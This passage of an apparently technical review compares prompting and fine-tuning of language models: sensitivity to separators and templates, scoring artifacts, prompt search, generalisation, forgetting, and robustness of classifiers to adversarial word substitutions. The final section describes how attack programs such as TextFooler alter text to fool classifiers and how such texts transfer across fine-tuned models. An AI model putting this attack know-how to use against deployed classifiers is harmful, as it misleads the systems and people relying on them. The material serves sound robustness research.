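| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.6 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models first on MMLU by choosing the separator. The gaps on ARC-Challenge were much smaller, so no single number describes how sensitive a model is.

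OpenAI's GPT-4o had the widest range on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an at sign. Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice. The best separator for Llama-3.1-8B was a new line, which many people would use anyway. An operator who follows ordinary habits may therefore avoid the worst results.

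Naming the separator in the prompt often helped. When Su and colleagues added a sentence that did this, Qwen's average MMLU accuracy over the 30 characters rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. They also fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on text with varied separators, but this didn't help. They suspect this was because the training text contained no demonstrations.

When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Attention to the correct entry was 25% higher with a new line than with a space, so the separator seems to affect how well the model finds the relevant part of the prompt.

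### Which models are less sensitive

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how formatting changes affect the way a model combines words, even when its final answer stays the same. They looked for general patterns across 50 open-weight models.

The method hides words and records how the score for the right answer changes. Take the words "not" and "funny" in a review whose correct label is negative. If *v* is the model's score for "negative", the joint effect of the two words is

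*I* = *v*(both) − *v*("not" only) − *v*("funny" only) + *v*(neither).

*I* is 2.3 when the scores are 1.5, 0.2, −1.0 and 0. Neither word alone strongly suggests a negative review, but the combination does. Qin and colleagues also calculated such effects for larger groups of words, then repeated the calculation with a slightly different template.

For each important effect, the researchers divided the change between templates by the average size of the two values. The result is 0 if nothing changes, about 0.67 if the effect doubles, and 2 if it reverses direction. Averages for the 50 models ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. By this measure, even the steadiest model combined words quite differently when the capitals or separators changed, though its answer often stayed the same.

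Instruction-trained models were almost always steadier than their base models, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series. *Dense* models, which use all their weights for every token, were steadier than *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Qin and colleagues suggest that a new template may send the same words to different sub-networks. Demonstrations also helped, and for most models the first one brought the largest improvement.

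The finding about size conflicts with some measurements of accuracy. Sadrieh cites work on Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 with 7 billion weights to 0.156 with 70 billion. In Su and colleagues' tests on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the gap between separators was 29 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 40 for the larger. A model may combine words more steadily on average and still fail badly on one format, so size is a poor reason to skip testing.

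Models that write out their reasoning before answering may be more robust to changes in the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert tutor and prescribed a method, and the third required a single letter. None of the eight models showed a significant overall difference in scores between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively.

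When scores are that close to 100%, a better prompt can't raise them much, although a bad one could still have lowered them. The two small models in the test scored between 57% and 63%, and their averages changed by less than two points. That is encouraging, but Ku compared only three reasonable prompts and did not try 30 separators.

Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the vectors that small models compute for prompts with the same meaning. If Δ*h* is the difference between two such vectors and *g* is the gradient of the answer's log probability, then for small differences

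|Δ log *p*| ≤ ‖*g*‖ · ‖Δ*h*‖.

In a Llama model with three billion weights, ‖Δ*h*‖ grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. Liu and Chu conclude that the model moves equivalent prompts apart when it should bring them together. However, the inequality gives only an upper bound on the change in the answer, so the actual change could be small even when the bound is large. It also relies on an approximation that may fail for differences as large as 70. Sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu made the two vectors equal at a chosen layer, which supports their account, but removing the difference partway through would probably make the outputs more alike whatever had caused the difference.

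### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. A common method compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. If the prompt leads a model to begin with "The answer is", the comparison may pick the wrong letter even though the model was about to give the right one. Programs that search for an exact phrase can make similar mistakes.

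Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual methods where available, and then by asking another language model whether each answer matched the correct one. Under the usual scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 results with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

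The fall is too large to dismiss, and human markers agreed closely with the judge on most of the benchmarks, so bad marking clearly explains much of the variation in these tests. It could also explain part of Su and colleagues' result, since they used a standard automated benchmark program.

But the average score can stay the same across prompts while the questions the model gets right change. Suppose one prompt gets the first 80 of 100 questions right and another gets the last 80 right. Both score 80%, yet on 40 of the questions only one of them is right. In Hua and colleagues' human marking, 86% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions came out the same, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did. Across all six benchmarks the figure was 73%, so on about a quarter of the questions the model was right under some templates and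 wrong under others.

Model rankings also remained unstable on the hardest questions. For four open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the average correlation between rankings under different templates was 0.15 with the usual marking and 0.50 with the judge, where 1 means identical rankings. On ARC-Challenge, using the judge raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer to a question. Across four model families, the average was 0.91 for paraphrases, 0.81 for changes of format and 0.41 for changes in the order of the answer options. The last figure may be too low, because they describe translating substituted labels back to the original options but do not clearly describe doing so for shuffled ones. Without that step, a model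 that chose the same option every time would be scored as inconsistent. Ku found no meaningful effect from shuffling.

A language model used as a judge needs its own prompt, which *JudgeSense* (2026) raises as an objection to Hua and colleagues' method. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two judge prompts with the same meaning on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. The sample is tiny, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against an answer key. The objection matters most for open-ended writing, where there is no key.

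Wording can have a large effect on creative tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's answers are when it is asked to invent an alien creature. Mistral Large 4, the most affected model, averaged 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Judges scored the responses, so rigid answer matching can't explain the difference, but some of the new words may have suggested a slightly different request.

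### Searching for a better prompt automatically

If small changes matter, a computer can search for good ones. Su and colleagues did a basic search of this kind when they tried 30 separators and identified the best. For each of the three smaller models, accuracy over three benchmarks was 5 to 12 points higher with the best separator than with the average one.

More capable methods generate new candidates. The program starts with one or more prompts, runs each on a set of labelled examples, and keeps the ones that score well. It then makes new versions of those and repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop improving. Some programs replace individual words. Others give a language model the mistakes made with a prompt and have it revise that prompt.

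*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a recent method of the second kind. A language model reads records of attempts at the task, including feedback on what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA tries the revision on a small batch of examples before testing it more fully. It keeps a varied pool of prompts, including some that do best on particular examples but not on average. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat a reinforcement-learning method by up to 20 points while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. These are the developers' own best cases, and gains on other tasks may be much smaller.

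Sadrieh's results support keeping a varied pool of prompts. In tests on four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst throughout. Searching for the prompt with the highest average can therefore discard one that handles certain inputs unusually well.

The search can be cheap. Testing 20 prompts on 100 examples takes 2,000 queries, and ten rounds take 20,000. At 600 input tokens per query and $2 per million tokens, the input costs $24, less than the $50 training run in the earlier break-even calculation. Output tokens and the model that writes the revisions cost extra. The operator also has to repeat the search when the task or model changes.

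A bigger problem is choosing a prompt that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the operator tests each on 50 examples. Each score then has a standard error of about 5.7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 90% on average. Real prompts tend to fail on some of the same examples, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The operator therefore needs to measure the chosen prompt's accuracy on examples not used in the search.

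Training can also make models less sensitive to phrasing. Sadrieh fine-tuned models on several phrasings of each task and found that for 57% of the trained weights, at least two phrasings pushed the weight in opposite directions. Two methods for resolving these conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. This avoids a new search for every task but requires access to the weights.

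### What a fair evaluation reports

An evaluation with one prompt measures that prompt and the model together. A fair comparison uses several prompts that ask for the same thing, chosen before anyone sees the results, and gives every model the same set. It reports the mean and standard deviation, and also the worst score, because an operator may happen to pick the worst prompt. Sadrieh cites a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording the prompt changed the models' ranking.

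An evaluation should also report how often each question gets the same answer across prompts, as Kamal and colleagues recommend. An average is enough for choosing between two models, but it can hide changes in individual answers, such as a customer's complaint going to the wrong department because of a stray capital letter. Some answers change even without an attacker, so this variation also provides a baseline for judging deliberate attacks.

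Comparing prompts requires a large enough test set. On one 77-question exam, a small model in Ku's study scored 53.2% with the first prompt and 70.1% with the third. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the two scores were 63.2% and 62.7%. The 17-point difference on the short exam was probably due to chance.

Demonstrations need the same treatment as wording. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, sorted patients' messages by urgency using prompts with 0, 4 or 12 demonstrations. Claude Haiku 4.5 with 12 demonstrations did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.475 compared with 0.378 for the best trained classifier. Macro-F1 counts each urgency level equally and has a maximum of 1. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the lead is uncertain, and a different set of 12 demonstrations might have changed the score. Only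 26 of the 300 test messages were emergencies, so missing one more would lower the share of emergencies caught by almost four percentage points but barely affect overall accuracy.

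## Which generalises better, examples in the prompt or examples used for training?

Adapting a model is useful only if what the model learns carries over to new inputs. Researchers call this *generalisation*, but they use the word for several different abilities, and whether prompting or training does better depends on the ability.

Suppose the ticket website adapts a model with reviews from its own visitors. The model may then have to label more reviews from the same visitors, or reviews from another source, such as an online shop where people write at greater length and complain about late deliveries. Researchers call this change of source a *distribution shift*. The model may also have to draw conclusions from the operator's material. For example, if the material says that a certain person directed a certain film, a visitor may name the film and ask who directed it, although the material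 never states the fact in that order.

### Early evidence from new sources

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models. They adapted most of the models with examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then tested the models on 15 other datasets, with passages from sources such as Reddit, the New York Times, Amazon reviews and medical articles. Almost every model scored lower on the new sources.

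Models that do well on SQuAD also tend to do well elsewhere, so the raw scores can't show which method copes best with the change itself. Awadalla and colleagues therefore fitted a trend line to the fully fine-tuned models. If *s* is a model's SQuAD score, *o* its average score on the other datasets and *f*(*s*) the average that the trend predicts, then

effective robustness = *o* − *f*(*s*).

Suppose fully fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD usually average 50 on other datasets. A prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and averages 58 on the others has an effective robustness of 8 points.

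By this measure, models that used only a prompt, with or without demonstrations, were more robust than fine-tuned ones. Prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples produced more robust models than other kinds of training. Models trained with LoRA, bottleneck adapters or prefix-tuning were no more or less robust than models with all their weights trained. Fine-tuning GPT-style models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 reduced their effective robustness.

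A model can have higher effective robustness and still give fewer correct answers. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with demonstrations by more than 10 points on SQuAD, and the two did about equally well on the other sources, so an operator choosing between them would have lost no accuracy overall by fine-tuning.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, found a more mixed pattern on other tasks. With BERT, prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust on average than conventional fine-tuning, but only when labelled examples were scarce. The advantage disappeared at about 130 examples for classifying reviews as positive or negative, and at about 1,000 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using the prompt template without training gave no further gain in robustness. They did not test examples placed in the prompt.

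Their results also depend on the particular shift. Larger models trained on SST-2, which consists of single sentences, were less robust when tested on IMDb film reviews, which run to paragraphs. Greater size did not help the models handle longer text. These experiments used naturally occurring text, and *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that the findings may not hold for text an attacker has altered.

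### Matching the models and the number of examples

Early comparisons often changed several things at once. Si and colleagues compared GPT-3, prompted with a few demonstrations, with RoBERTa-large trained on full datasets. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights, so its better results on shifted data could come from its size, from being given fewer examples of the task, or from prompting. Awadalla and colleagues covered far more models, but their fine-tuned models had at most 1.5 billion weights, while their prompted ones had up to 175 billion.

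*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed these differences. They took seven sizes of OPT, a family of next-word models that share the same pre-training data, and gave each model 16 examples, either as demonstrations in the prompt or as training data for prompt-based fine-tuning. They repeated this with ten random draws of examples.

The examples came from RTE or MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, one usually follows from the other, so a model can score well by counting shared words. The shifted test was part of HANS, a dataset built to catch this shortcut. HANS includes many pairs that share most of their words but where one sentence doesn't follow from the other, such as "The critic praised the director" and "The director praised the critic".

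The table shows how far ahead fine-tuning was on HANS, in percentage points. A negative number means that prompting did better.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Lead of fine-tuning, RTE examples | Lead of fine-tuning, MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights | 350 million weights | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

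The top row compares models of unequal size, as earlier comparisons did, and prompting does better. When the models are the same size, fine-tuning does clearly better at 6.7 and 13 billion weights and about as well as prompting at 30 billion. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern with Pythia, another model family, where fine-tuning led by 8 points at 6.9 billion weights and 6 points at 12 billion. On RTE, adding LoRA to prompt-based fine-tuning made little difference.

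Fine-tuning leads partly because the prompted models did badly. With RTE examples, all the prompted OPT models up to 6.7 billion weights had almost the same average on HANS, which suggests that they were close to guessing. The result shows that 16 demonstrations were not enough for these models, but it is weaker evidence about a model that can use demonstrations well.

The table doesn't support Mosbach and colleagues' further conclusion that fine-tuning also did better at 30 billion weights. The table reports the version of each fine-tuned model that scored best on ordinary RTE or MNLI examples, while some of their other results use the version that scored best on the shifted data. An operator needs labelled examples from the new source to pick a version by its score on shifted data. But in one test, 50 such examples were enough to rank the versions saved during training almost exactly as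 the full test set did, with a correlation of 0.99.

More training examples also improved the larger models' accuracy on HANS. This need not contradict Awadalla and colleagues' finding that robustness fell with more examples, because they measured effective robustness, the distance from a trend line. Effective robustness can fall even as accuracy on new sources rises, if accuracy on the original source rises faster. The shifts also differed, since HANS targets specific shortcuts that a change from Wikipedia to Reddit need not defeat.

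### One invented fact, taught in two ways

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether a model can draw conclusions from what it has been taught, which neither group did. They used invented facts, which the model could not have learned in pre-training. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the documents in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave to a right answer and to wrong ones.

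One set contained a hundred comparisons between imaginary things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each appeared in ten training examples with different opening words. In the test, the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".

One of the probabilities that fine-tuning on the original sentence raises is

*p*("glon" | "femp are more dangerous than").

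The test depends on different ones, such as

*p*("less" | "glon are") and *p*("more" | "glon are"),

together with the probabilities of the words after them. Nothing in the training sentence directly raises the probability of "less dangerous than femp" after "glon are". Repeating the sentence with a new opening doesn't help, because the names stay in the same order.

When the fact is in the prompt, the model's attention layers can still retrieve both names, the comparison and the order from the original sentence when it reaches "glon are". Pre-training text contains many pairs such as "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Anna", often close together, so the model can apply a pattern it already has. This is a likely explanation of the difference, but the experiment measured only the answers.

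The pattern does have to come from earlier training. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models from scratch to continue curves from examples in the prompt. Both were trained on the same four sine and cosine curves. One was also trained on a sum of two of those curves, and the other on a fifth single curve. Zhang and colleagues then tested both on a sum of all four curves, which neither had seen in training. After 11 to 20 examples in the prompt, the squared error was 0.004 for the model trained on a sum and 0.206 for the other.

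### Where each method drew the right conclusions

In-context learning generalised better than fine-tuning in most of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, but the margin varied widely. It was largest on a set of 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always appeared before the description. The model was then given the description and had to choose the right name from four options.

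Gemini was right almost every time with the whole dataset in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Other celebrities' names had appeared in the training set both before and after their descriptions, so the model had learned to produce those names after a description and gave them the highest probability whatever the description was.

In-context learning had a smaller lead for femp and glon. Nonsense words seem to make long prompts harder to use, since Gemini's score on the celebrities also fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense. In-context learning may therefore have a larger lead for ordinary company documents than for the invented facts.

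Another set tested syllogisms. For example, the model had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because some syllogisms can be solved by associating words that occur together, though most forms can't. In-context learning did much better than fine-tuning.

The most realistic dataset contained 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals here. The facts were connected, so a model trained on "birds include eagles", for example, might infer "eagles are a type of bird" from a separate statement that eagles have wings. In-context learning was still moderately better overall, but it had almost no advantage when the articles gave only one fact about a category and the model had to work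 out the rest.

The two methods did not use the same amount of data in this test. Gemini did worse with very long prompts, so the researchers put only about an eighth of the articles in the prompt. The articles repeated many facts, which limits the effect of leaving the rest out. Any disadvantage fell on prompting, which still generalised better than training.

Model size can reverse the result: fine-tuning beat in-context learning on syllogisms with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Lampinen and colleagues tested no other model families and no reasoning models, so the size of the gap in current systems is still an open question.

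They also invented a procedure for rewriting formulas that, for example, turns *b*^*x* into *x*^*b*. In-context learning was better with only a few examples, but its score hardly changed as they added more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

### Putting the conclusions into the training data

If fine-tuning fails because no training sentence states the conclusion, one remedy is to add sentences that do. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write them. They gave it each training sentence on its own and asked for rephrasings and reversals, so that "femp are more dangerous than glon" could yield "glon are less dangerous than femp". They also gave it the whole training set along with one document and asked what followed from the two together. They then fine-tuned on the original data plus all these inferences.

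This matched in-context learning on the celebrities and beat it in many of the other tests, and it helped the smaller model too. Training on separate sentences rather than whole documents made the additions more effective, probably because the model can predict a rephrased fact from an earlier statement of it in the same document. The error is then small and the weights hardly change.

Like the rest of training, generating the inferences only has to be done once. However, wrong inferences would also become training data, so someone has to check for them. The method also depends on guessing which kinds of conclusion users will need.

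### A comparison with invented grammars

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that natural language is a poor basis for these comparisons because the test data may have appeared in pre-training and nobody can say exactly how different two sources of text are. They instead used strings of digits generated by made-up grammars. In one grammar, one symbol becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and further rules combine such pieces into longer strings.

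They taught the strings to 18 open-weight base models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, by full fine-tuning or by including the strings in the prompt. The test score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen valid string a higher probability than a randomly chosen string with a single error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Fine-tuning usually generalised better than in-context learning to new strings from the same grammar. Every model scored above 0.99 after enough fine-tuning, for example on 512 strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. A few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, did nearly as well with strings in the prompt as with fine-tuning on the same number of strings. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens the grammar used, and did worst with tokens that are rare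 in pre-training text.

Ghosh and colleagues tested generalisation to other languages by changing between one and five rules of the grammar. The first change turned "1 2 3" into "1 3 2". The two methods scored about equally, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. A high score may not be desirable here, because a model that has learned the original grammar perfectly should treat "1 3 2" as an error.

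Ghosh and colleagues also repeated the comparison on MNLI, using sentence pairs from familiar and unfamiliar genres. Fine-tuning did better on both, which agrees with Mosbach and colleagues' findings. On unfamiliar languages the two methods tied, but Ghosh and colleagues recommend prompting because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. Their language results don't conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' findings, because recognising a valid string requires no deduction from stated facts.

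### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, can make a model permanently worse at tasks it used to do well. This is called *forgetting*, and LoRA and full fine-tuning can differ in how much of it they cause even when they do equally well on the new task.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on computer code or mathematics. Some models trained on billions of tokens of running text, and others on instructions with answers. The table gives their scores on abilities they had before this training, and a higher score means the model kept more.

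| Training material | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, running text | 0.545 | 0.617 | 256 |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 | 64 |
| Mathematics, running text | 0.613 | 0.616 | 256 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 | 256 |

LoRA forgot clearly less after training on code, but at rank 256 it had almost no advantage on mathematics. Forgetting generally increased with longer training. It was lowest after training on running text about mathematics, which is mostly English sentences and so resembles ordinary pre-training text.

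*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. This suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less simply because it learns less of the new task. But in a series of runs with RoBERTa-base, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. Operators have reason to be careful about this, because high learning rates suit LoRA.

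Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the forgetting to particular changes in the weight matrices. Any matrix *W* is a sum of rank-1 pieces like those in a LoRA adapter,

*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Here *v* is a piece's input pattern, *u* its output direction and *σ* its strength. After full fine-tuning, the strongest pieces still resemble those of the base model. LoRA often adds strong pieces unlike any in the base model, called *intruder dimensions*. Reducing their strength after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, with very little loss on the new task. Intruder dimensions also build up when an operator trains a model on one task after another, and LoRA models tend to do worse in that situation.

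LoRA can still forget enough to matter in practice. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA improved on the new task but lost substantial earlier performance. A penalty for moving away from the base model preserved about 4 percentage points of that performance. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model learned the new task less well or more slowly. Training on a narrow task can also sometimes cause bad behaviour far outside it.

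### Choosing a method

Fine-tuning is usually the better choice for an operator that has a few hundred labelled examples and expects new inputs to resemble them. If there are only a handful of examples, a large model may do as well with them in the prompt as it would after fine-tuning on them, but the matched comparisons give little reason to expect this of a small model.

For inputs from a new source, the claim that prompting is more robust holds mainly for effective robustness and for comparisons between unequal models. The operator will learn more by labelling some of those inputs and testing both methods on them. Fifty labelled inputs may be enough to reject a version that fails badly, but choosing between two good systems takes several hundred, because chance affects the results of smaller tests too much.

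When users will ask for conclusions that the documents imply but don't state, a capable model should have the documents in its prompt if they fit. If they don't fit, or if sending them with every request costs too much, the operator can fine-tune the model on the documents together with checked inferences from them. An operator who also needs the model for other tasks should test its performance on those tasks before and after training, even with LoRA.

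## Are prompted and few-shot classifiers easier to fool with altered text?

The unfamiliar inputs in the previous comparisons came from people who weren't trying to mislead a model. An attacker can keep substituting words until the classifier gives the wrong label. A model can handle ordinary reviews from a new source well and still fail against this kind of attack.

In 2023, two groups of researchers tested whether prompt-based fine-tuning makes a classifier easier to fool than conventional fine-tuning with a new output layer. One group concluded that it does, and the other that it makes the classifier harder to fool. Their results were closer than these conclusions suggest, because with the same number of training examples, prompt-based fine-tuning was about as accurate on altered text as conventional fine-tuning in one study and more accurate in the other.

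### A ready-made set of altered texts

An easy way to test a classifier is to run it on texts that somebody has already altered. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a set of such texts for several standard language tasks. The examples come from 14 attack methods. Some methods change single words and others change whole sentences, and people wrote some of the examples by hand. Automatic methods sometimes produced as many as 90% invalid examples, so people checked the texts before they were included.

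In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala and colleagues tested ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked-word model with 235 million weights, on six AdvGLUE tasks. They trained it in five ways, including LM-BFF, PET and iPET. LM-BFF, from Gao and colleagues, is prompt-based fine-tuning with demonstrations added to each input. For PET (pattern-exploiting training), they used four pairs of template and verbalizer but left out the usual unlabelled text. iPET adds 500 unlabelled texts, which its models label for each other over three rounds.

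| Method | Labelled examples | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on altered texts | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fine-tuning | Full training set | 91.7% | 59.3% | 32.4 | 35.3% |
| Conventional fine-tuning | 64 per class | 66.2% | 50.9% | 15.3 | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 64 per class | 81.4% | 51.3% | 30.1 | 36.9% |
| PET | 64 per class | 78.6% | 57.2% | 21.4 | 27.2% |
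| iPET | 64 per class in each of two draws | 80.8% | 58.1% | 22.7 | 28.1% |

The last column is the measure that Nookala and colleagues relied on. If *a* is the accuracy on the original texts and *b* the accuracy on the altered ones, then

relative drop = (*a* − *b*)/*a*.

By this measure, LM-BFF is slightly less robust than conventional fine-tuning on the full training set, with a drop of 36.9% compared with 35.3%. In percentage points, however, LM-BFF dropped less, by 30.1 points compared with 32.4. Because both differences are small and the ranking depends on the measure, these results are weak evidence that prompts make a model easier to fool.

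The relative drop also favours models that were poor to begin with, since a classifier that guessed at random would have a relative drop of about zero. Conventional fine-tuning on 64 examples per class has the smallest drop in the table, but it got only 56.9% of the original texts right on RTE, a task with two possible answers.

An operator who expects attacks needs to know how many altered texts the model will get right. Conventional fine-tuning on the full training set classified the most altered texts correctly, but it needs far more labels than the other methods, about 67,000 for SST-2. With 64 examples per class, LM-BFF and conventional fine-tuning were almost equally accurate on altered texts, at 51.3% and 50.9%, but LM-BFF was 15 percentage points more accurate on the original texts.

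The choice of base model mattered more than any of this. With LM-BFF and 64 examples per class, BERT-large got 29.9% of the altered SST-2 sentences right, while RoBERTa-large, which is about the same size, got 58.8%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the alterations were steering BERT towards the wrong answer. Size also helped, as the smallest ALBERT model, with 12 million weights, scored 34.2% and the largest scored 54.1%.

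Adding labelled examples helped less, and less consistently. On SST-2, the largest ALBERT model's accuracy on altered sentences was 56.5% with 16 examples per class, 54.1% with 64 and 63.1% with 256.

### Attacks made for the model under test

Raman and colleagues ran attack programs directly against trained models. One, TextFooler, finds the words that most affect the model's answer and tries replacements with similar meanings, checking the result as it goes. They let the programs change up to 30% of the words in news articles and 10% in other texts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on full datasets, once with a new output layer and once with templates, and attacked both versions on the same 1,000 test texts.

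On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy before the attack was 80.6% with the output layer and 82.0% with templates. Under TextFooler, it fell to 28.2% with the output layer and 42.9% with templates. These are relative losses of 65% and 48%, so templates did better on both measures. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 40.2% with the output layer and 46.9% with templates. Across three datasets and four attacks, the advantage of templates averaged about 8 points.

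The amount of training data explains part of the disagreement with Nookala and colleagues. They mainly compared a prompt-based model trained on 64 examples per class with a conventional model trained on the full dataset, whereas Raman and colleagues gave both methods the same data. Raman and colleagues also repeated their test on small samples of AG News, a dataset of news articles labelled by topic. With 60 articles, the conventional model hardly learned the task, but the prompt-based one did well. With 5% of the dataset (about 6,000 articles), prompt-based fine-tuning was roughly as robust as conventional fine-tuning on all 120,000.

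The type of attack also matters. A ready-made test set is the same for every model and people can check its examples, but it doesn't target the mistakes of the model under test. A model may therefore score well on it and still have weaknesses that a tailored attack is designed to find. AdvGLUE measures robustness to reused attacks, while Raman and colleagues tested robustness to an attacker who can query the classifier repeatedly. The studies also used different base models, and only LM-BFF put demonstrations in the input, so no single cause accounts for the whole difference.

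Altered text that fools one model can also fool a model fine-tuned from it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, attacked 20 classifiers from Hugging Face and succeeded 52.7% of the time on average. They also examined ten chains in which people had fine-tuned one public model to make another. Of the altered texts that fooled the earlier model, 71.3% also fooled the later one. An attacker who can't query a classifier may therefore be able to practise on the public model it came from. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by an average of 12.6% for models based on BERT, but lowered it for models based on ELECTRA, another architecture.

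### Why templates helped

Raman and colleagues tested three explanations for the advantage of templates. One is that the new output layer causes the weakness because its weights start out random. Early in training, these random weights pass poor error signals back into the base model, which may damage features it learned in pre-training. In RoBERTa, the new layer contains a 768 by 768 matrix of 589,824 random weights, followed by a much smaller matrix that produces the label scores.

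The researchers removed or replaced parts of this layer and measured accuracy under TextFooler each time.

| Version of RoBERTa-base | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard new output layer | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| New output layer without the large random matrix | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| Small matrix trained first, large random matrix kept | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Small matrix trained first, large random matrix removed | 37.5% | 46.5% |
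| Pre-trained word scores in place of the new layer, no template | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| One template | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| Four templates | 42.9% | 51.4% |

On BoolQ, removing the large random matrix made the conventional model at least as robust as the model with a single template. On AG News, it closed about two-thirds of the robustness gap. These results support the explanation and mean that an operator can get much of the benefit without a template by using a simpler output layer.

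Another explanation is that filling a gap in a sentence resembles pre-training, so fine-tuning has less to change. To test this, Raman and colleagues trained both versions from random weights, without pre-training, and the template's advantage disappeared. On BoolQ, the template version scored 11.7% under TextFooler and the output-layer version scored 14.8%, a difference within the margins of error.

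That result shows that templates help only in a pre-trained model, but the random output layer could still be the whole cause of their advantage. If every weight is random, a random output layer is no worse than the rest of the model, so the advantage should vanish under either explanation. The AG News figures are better evidence that the resemblance to pre-training matters, because some of the template's advantage remained after the random output layer was removed.

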